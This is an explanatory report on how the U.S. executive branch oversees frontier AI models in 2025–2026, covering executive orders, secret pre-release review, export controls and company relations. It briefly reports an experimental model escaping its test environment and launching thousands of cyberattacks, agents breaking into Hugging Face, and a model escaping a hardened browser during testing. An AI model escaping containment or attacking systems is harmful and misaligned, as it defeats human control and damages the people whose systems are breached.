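# How the U.S. executive branch regulates AI, and how AI companies build relations with the administration

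## How U.S. policy moved from deregulation to intervention

The U.S. executive branch makes most federal decisions about artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general law on how companies may develop or release AI models, so presidents have used executive orders, powers that Congress granted for other purposes, government contracts, and requests that have no legal force. Since the spring of 2026, these efforts have centered on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

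Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to leave AI companies alone. By late 2026 his administration was reviewing frontier models before release, had used export controls to take two of them off the market, and had moved to exclude one developer from military supply chains. Officials had wide discretion in these decisions and often made them company by company, so every developer has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the administration. They have tried to do this through contracts, concessions, lobbying, donations and personal access to the president.

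### What a president can do without a new law

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds officials, but it binds a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president power over that company. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. The next president can easily cancel an order by signing a new one.

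The central order for frontier models is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It set up voluntary government review of some frontier models before release. The order cites no particular statute as its basis and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. It also includes a standard provision that preserves any authority the law grants to a department. That provision mattered ten days after the signing, because the order did not prevent the Commerce Department from using a compulsory power of its own against Anthropic.

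Congress grants compulsory powers of that kind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a license before exporting sensitive goods or technology. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. Congress wrote neither law with frontier models in mind, but Joe Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI developers, and Trump has applied the Export Control Reform Act to them.

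The government is also a large customer, so it can write conditions into a contract or stop buying. It can go further with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

Officials can also pressure companies informally, through requests that no law obliges a company to grant but that it has reason to grant because the same officials could hurt it by other means. In June 2026, for example, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. An unnamed adviser to several frontier developers described them as "walking on eggshells", and industry representatives told Politico that they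 hesitated even to ask the White House what its policy was because they feared export controls.

Companies in turn lobby officials. Lobbying means trying to change a government decision by communicating with the people who make it, usually through paid staff or hired firms, and federal law requires much of it to appear in public filings. Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. It is much harder to establish than lobbying, because the resulting policy can look the same whether an official was influenced by an industry or already agreed with it.

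### Which bodies matter

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| White House | Executive orders, coordination among the agencies, and the president's direct dealings with chief executives |
| Commerce Department | Export licenses, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and tests of frontier models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) | Military contracts and supply chain risk designations |
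| National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency | The decision on which models have enough hacking ability to fall under the June 2026 order |
| Treasury Department | A clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and contact with the banks |

BIS is much more powerful than CAISI, the other Commerce body, because it can forbid a transaction, while CAISI can test only what developers agree to hand over. Most of the large developers have agreed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI when Trump signed the June 2026 order, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

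CSIS also criticized how the order divides the work. Treasury leads the clearinghouse, while the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise only advise. The analysts attributed this to the influence of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had taken the lead with banks and developers that spring. They also objected to the role of Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, in the provisions on model review, which suggested to them that political judgment would outrank technical judgment. The order's text supports a milder reading, since it requires the agencies to consult the chief of staff while they design the process but gives the decision on each model to the director of the NSA. CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026) reported that Trump announced on November 8, 2026, that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles.

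### From Biden's reporting duties to deregulation

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised at the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities before release and to share what they learned about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. Companies faced no specific penalty for breaking these commitments.

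Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold above every model publicly known at the time. Such a company had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of its safety tests, but it did not have to ask for permission. Most of the order's other provisions were instructions to agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

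In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a BIS regulation that would have sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced American chips. It would also have required export licenses for the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most capable closed models.

Trump reversed most of this within months. He revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to review their actions under the old order, undo any that hindered American dominance in AI, and produce an action plan. In May, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The AI Action Plan, released in July, recommended more than 90 measures, most of them meant to remove regulatory obstacles,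 speed up data center construction and spread American technology abroad. The same day, Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that set up a national effort to sell complete packages of American AI to allies.

The administration's deregulatory policy always had an exception for security. The Action Plan recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. CAISI is a renamed version of an institute that Biden founded to work on AI safety. Because the administration had kept it, it still had some means of examining frontier models when it later wanted to.

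Shivaram (2026), in *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, recalled that safety played no part in the administration's AI policy in its first year and that Vice President JD Vance used his first trip abroad to scold European governments. At a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, the president offered help instead of rules: "We're making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders*). The administration also tried to keep the states from regulating. In January 2026, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI czar, still warned that the country could lose its lead because of pessimism. He cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful (Fortune, 2026). Some Republicans already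 disagreed. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had called for more limits on data center construction in December 2025.

### Why April 2026 changed the argument

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that the company said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The model could also chain several flaws into one attack. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and also showed it first to a chosen group.

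Earlier warnings about AI had mostly concerned harms that officials could treat as distant or speculative, but a tool for breaking into bank computers was an immediate and concrete threat. Fortune (2026) reported that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting at the Treasury about the risk. Federal agencies scrambled for access to Mythos like everyone else, and CSIS observed that developers, rather than the government, were now setting the pace of the technology and the terms of the debate on national cybersecurity. Even an administration that did not want to regulate AI could be uncomfortable with a private company deciding which American banks and utilities could prepare for an attack.

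The June 2026 order does not name Mythos, but there is good evidence that the model prompted the change in policy. Accounts with different views of the policy agree that it did, and Bessent met with the banks before there was any public sign of the change.

The administration was divided over what to do about it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, floated a system modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Drug companies must show the agency that a new medicine is safe and works before they can sell it. A similar rule for AI would have put the burden of proof on developers and kept each covered model off the market until officials approved it. It would almost certainly have required an act of Congress. Technology companies and other parts of the White House pushed back. Bessent took a position in between.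 He had warned the banks, but in Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said that keeping the lead over China was of the utmost importance and that the government did not want to "stifle innovation". Officials contradicted one another in public for days, and a former Trump White House official complained to The Hill of "flip-flopping" and of "no clear direction or leader driving the agenda".

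Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 with chief executives attending, but canceled the signing hours before. He told reporters that he did not like parts of the text and would not do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, told its clients that Trump reportedly acted after Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar, raised concerns. Trump signed a weaker version in private on June 2.

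Observers disagreed about how much the executive order changed policy. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a fundamental departure from the hands-off approach. CSIS saw very little change because the review was voluntary, the large developers were already letting CAISI test their models, and the order opened by praising the refusal to burden the industry. CSIS's view fits the text better, but it failed as a forecast almost immediately. On June 12, BIS sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person used its new models, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users.

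Thirteen months after the administration threw out a published rule on the export of model weights, it was controlling access to models by private letter. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that this did far more damage than anything Biden had attempted. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that because officials had dismissed the risks, "there's been no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", and that the result was an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan was defending his own side's record, but Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, made a similar complaint when he asked for a formal process in place of one-off licenses. In the administration's defense, a model that can break into most of the world's software may be on sale within weeks, while a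 rule takes months to write.

### The president's changing statements

Trump's public remarks were not a reliable guide to policy. On May 15, 2026, flying home from a summit in Beijing, he said that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). Six days later he refused to sign the draft order. In June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable, California Insider reported that he no longer viewed Anthropic as a national security threat.

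The next push toward intervention came from an accident in July, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*. "We're looking at controls," Trump said on July 29, adding that he did not want restrictions that would leave the country second to China. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks", according to Semafor. The government's response over the summer was modest. By August 4, Gioino (2026) reported, the White House had finished the terms of its voluntary framework for testing models' cyber abilities, and it met AI companies that day to discuss them. Criticism no longer came from only one party. Senate Democrats called the policy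 ad hoc, and Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of the president, wanted at least a basic regulatory framework, as PYMNTS noted in August.

In September the reversals came within days of each other. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. On Sunday Trump rejected a slowdown but left room for safeguards (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*; Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). On Monday he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". In six posts that day, he accused opponents of AI and data centers of a "SICK conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (RTL Today, 2026, *'I am the hoax buster'*).

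Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, attributed the outburst to Trump's view of AI as a race that the country was winning, a building boom and a rising stock market that he regarded as his own. Sacks had supplied the idea that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" was manufacturing the alarm. This is interpretation, though it fits the posts. Trump also took credit for an intervention on the same day that he rejected rules, saying that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

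Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump hosted the people he had attacked. Executives including Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia came to the White House (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The companies agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits and safeguards to keep AI systems from hacking into others (Slashdot, *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards*, 2026). Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force"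 led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

In the November midterm elections, the Republicans lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate. Days later, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far this openness went. The defeat may have prompted the softer tone, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and Trump had said much the same in May and on the day before the "hoax" posts.

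Over these months Trump moved toward admitting that AI carries risks that call for some safeguards. He did not move toward general rules for all developers, and he tied nearly every concession to staying ahead of China. He accepted only guardrails that companies volunteered for or that officials could apply case by case. As a result, what a few people in Washington think of a developer is itself a business risk for that company.

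## Government review of AI models before release

The June 2026 order is the closest the administration has come to a general procedure for frontier models. In it, the administration invites developers to show the government their most capable models early, but most of the details are in documents that officials have classified or declined to publish. The order itself is public, so it is the most reliable basis for judging the rest.

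### The order, step by step

Section 3 of the White House's order deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models, which means scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. The process measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model. This is the order's only criterion, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

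The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The order explicitly gives the director power only over the threshold, but it names nobody else to rule on individual models, and it is usually read as giving the director both jobs. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The NSA has deep expertise in breaking into computers, but it does not usually publish the reasons for its decisions, which companies expect a civilian regulator to do.

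The developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model under development meets the designation. No provision requires a company to do so. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so they may hold some back. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to identify the risks.

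The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft set this window at 90 days. Under the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them simply as 30 days before release. A covered model could therefore be available to the government for a month, and then to selected organizations for an open-ended period, before ordinary customers get it.

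The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. It also has its own uses for early access, since some of the reviewers are prospective customers. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

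The developer and the government "collaborate" to choose the remaining partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations that should get such help. It contains no criteria for choosing among applicants and no rule for who decides when a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

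The cybersecurity clearinghouse addresses a problem that early access creates. If many organizations use a powerful model to scan the same widely used software, they will find many of the same flaws, overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports, and may expose a flaw before a fix exists. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a body that would coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and help distribute the fixes. Participation is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that holding so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers.

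Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had wanted this design, in which the government would see new models first but could not block them, since the spring, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorizes, so it did not prevent the June 12 letter to Anthropic.

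Lawyers who read the order when it came out were split much as the think tanks were. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) called it light-touch, as CSIS had. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers, a question that a case put to the test within weeks.

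### CAISI's agreements with developers

The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had been testing frontier models for the government before Trump signed it. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. Those agreements did not provide for public reports on the results or include the other frontier developers.

CAISI filled most of that gap in the spring of 2026 through agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Particle.news' *U.S. Reaches Deals With Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI* reported that CAISI's staff can work in classified settings and examine versions of a model without its safety guardrails. A finished model usually refuses a request to attack a bank, so testers need a version without guardrails to learn what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals or stealing the model.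 CAISI also renegotiated its older arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's directives, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*.

The results of these tests have become harder for outsiders to follow. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after the order, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments.

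### The framework that the White House has not published

An unnamed White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

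Officials went through the final text with companies at the White House on August 4. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Nolan (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even they have had to work largely from memory.

The public knows the framework's contents through people who attended or heard about these meetings. Several of them described the terms for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. They said a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service, while anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines. The framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. During the review, the terms limit which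 employees can use the model and require secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions.

If this account is right, the framework departs from the order in two ways. The order covers any model with enough hacking ability, open or closed, while the framework leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The order's test also covers only cyber capability, whereas the framework's "national security risks" could include much more. Axios' sources said the document defined neither that phrase nor "state-of-the-art", and one of them summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

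The framework also had no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. That gap was conspicuous after July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

People outside the process, and in some cases inside it, have no public answer to several basic questions:

- Which models has the government designated as covered, and how far above the threshold are they?
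- Which companies may read the terms? Officials briefed only those they invited, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that other firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.
- Who qualifies as a trusted partner? De Mooy put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria. It is also unclear whether allied governments can qualify.
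- When does the 30-day clock start, and can officials extend it?
- What happens after a bad result? The order has no provision for a model that worries the reviewers, and none for a developer that thinks they are wrong.

In August, officials told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text. In October, Conner still asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether it ruled out sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

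### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was due for release after Trump had signed the order but before officials had written the benchmark or the framework. The company had planned an open launch. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

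Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24, Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who, the source said, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

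OpenAI's own tests gave the request some support. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. It found bugs and some components of an attack in two widely used browsers but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way someone might use a model.

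The limited preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved them. Altman's comments fit Axios's account. According to teiss, he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. It had agreed to this one because it believed that was the quickest way to a broad release.

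CAISI tested the model further over the next week and a half, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing one person familiar with the situation, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions rested entirely with the companies and that any tests or meetings were voluntary. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

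The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The order gave officials no legal power to forbid the launch, and they did not claim any. OpenAI nevertheless gave up the launch it wanted, let the government influence its customer list, and waited for officials to finish their tests. This happened without the benchmark or framework the order had promised, so nobody could have told OpenAI in advance what the model had to do to pass.

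### Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the next important case, and the framework was finished by then. This time the company acted before the government did, announcing on August 7 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

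By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributed the delay to the company's own safety policy and to the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. The paper did not mention a government request.

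Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the government had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying users. According to Fortune (2026), it limited access to the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers that included the U.S. government. OpenAI would not name the other members.

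OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet there was no public sign that officials had asked for limits or chosen customers. The framework may have made the process more routine. OpenAI may also have anticipated what officials would want, since it restricted the most sensitive features itself. Neither the company nor the administration has published the review's length or findings, so it is unclear whether the government would have let a less cautious developer release a similar model.

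### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that government review amounts to licensing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the government's steps create a licensing regime in combination, though not individually, because the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it. He adds that developers cannot safely refuse and that Congress has not explicitly authorized any of this. The evidence is stronger for some of these premises than for others.

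The claim about standards is only partly documented. The order creates a classified threshold at which a model becomes subject to review, but no public document sets a level of safety that a model must reach before its developer can release it. The closest thing to such a standard is Lutnick's reported wish that every relevant part of the government approve GPT-5.6, and that report comes from one unnamed source.

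There is better evidence that officials influence who gets a model early. The order provides for it, and OpenAI acknowledged receiving the government's request and sharing its partner list. Altman's complaint strongly suggests that officials did more than note the names.

The sources conflict on whether the government controlled the timing of the release. It is documented that OpenAI postponed its open launch at the government's request. Only one unnamed source said that officials then cleared the release, and an unnamed White House official denied it. Conner treats the Axios report as evidence that government approval had become formal, but a single disputed account can't establish that.

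Refusal can harm a developer. The Commerce Department's June 12 letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from the market, and Conner argues that this serves as an implicit threat to every other developer. He also cites the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Conner infers that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. He is surely right that OpenAI took note, but it could have noticed the threat without acting on it. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cooperate, and at least some safety reasons. Conner's explanation is plausible because industry representatives described a general fear of export controls to Politico, but no public document shows that this fear drove OpenAI's decision.

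The administration's best reply is the order's disclaimer, but it settles less than either side suggests. In Axios' account of the White House official's denial, the order bars any mandatory licensing, but the text only declines to authorize it. Conner calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. Legally, they did not contradict it, because the Commerce Department relied on export controls, which the order left intact. His point is stronger as a description of incentives, because a company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider everything the government can do to it, including under laws the order does not mention.

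CSIS initially judged the order light-touch, assuming that companies could decline with few consequences. The June 12 letter undermined that assumption before anyone had used the new procedure.

Conner's conclusion has support outside his party. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The two want different remedies, because Conner wants Congress to write rules for developers and Thierer objects to burdening them.

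Conner also warns that officials could abuse their power by secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or by holding back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. He presents these as hypothetical and gives no evidence that anything like them has happened. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

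"De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 release well, but whether it describes a lasting system is less certain. Astra went through review with no known government conditions, and outsiders know too little about other releases to say which case is typical.

### What the secrecy protects

Security is a serious argument for keeping parts of the process secret. Foreign intelligence services would learn from a published benchmark which attacks the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which ones it cannot yet stop. Developers could also tune a model to score just below a known threshold. Companies that volunteer unreleased models for review will stop if they don't trust officials to protect their trade secrets.

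De Mooy, one of the framework's critics, considers security review before release reasonable in principle and agrees that some of the technical detail should be classified. She points to export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length or hardware performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company could look up whether a rule applied to it without learning how the government tested anything. She proposes the same for AI, along with a fixed maximum review period, release by default when time runs out, written reasons, and a right to appeal to another authority.

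The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmark than for the rest of the framework. A foreign spy would learn little from knowing how long a review can last or how a company appeals. The administration has also chosen not to classify the framework, so it cannot easily claim that publishing it would endanger the country. Officials might reasonably want to revise the terms in private while models change every few months, but that is an argument about convenience, and they could instead publish a dated text and amend it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, described a wider problem, which is that the question of who may use these models is moving quietly out of open politics.

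### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. Its mandate is to coordinate the federal government's work so that the United States leads in a technology he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He also said it would protect and improve American lives, but he outlined no specific actions or oversight, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

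Clayton, the national intelligence director, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). This is a much broader group than the companies that officials invited to read the framework.

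Clayton's selection strengthens the position of the intelligence agencies, which already had the main role in deciding which models the order covers. As a member, the Federal Trade Commission differs from those agencies because it can investigate companies and take them to court. Trump did not connect either official's existing powers to the review of models, so the announcement is better evidence of who has influence with him than of any new procedure.

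### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the U.S. government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies decided to switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

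On December 2, before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

The strongest practical case for giving the government early and confidential warning is that, if the companies had published their methods at once, attackers could have started work before banks and government networks had time to change their systems. But the secrecy also means that everyone else has to trust a few companies and officials about how serious the problem is. It also creates a conflict for the NSA, which protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and so has a use for a weakness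 that nobody has repaired.

The discovery also exposed a limit of the June 2026 order. Its review focuses on models that developers are preparing to release, and officials had reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. In this case, the important information came from the companies' own tests of unreleased models, and nothing in the order would have required them to report it.

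## Export controls used to withdraw a model

The June 2026 order gives officials no power to keep a model off the market. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department claimed that power under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Within hours, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable to everyone, including Americans.

### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software, and "technology", defined in the act as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A company that wants to export an item on BIS's list of controlled items checks the item's classification and destination. If the rules require a license, the company must apply and wait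 for a decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review the applications.

BIS can also require a license because of who will receive an item or what they will do with it. A part that a company can ship to a hospital without a license can require one if it is going to a missile program.

The deemed export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An American firm that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa therefore needs any license it would need to send them to India. The rule does not cover releases to U.S. citizens or permanent residents.

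Unlike most of these rules, an is-informed letter is private. BIS uses it to tell one company that it now needs a license for a stated product or customer. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment period. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly before 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). They mostly stopped sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers that might have links to weapons programs, and BIS often followed them with a public restriction. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign person in the world.

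### From release to shutdown

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the U.S. government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In its own statements, Anthropic mentions only the testing.

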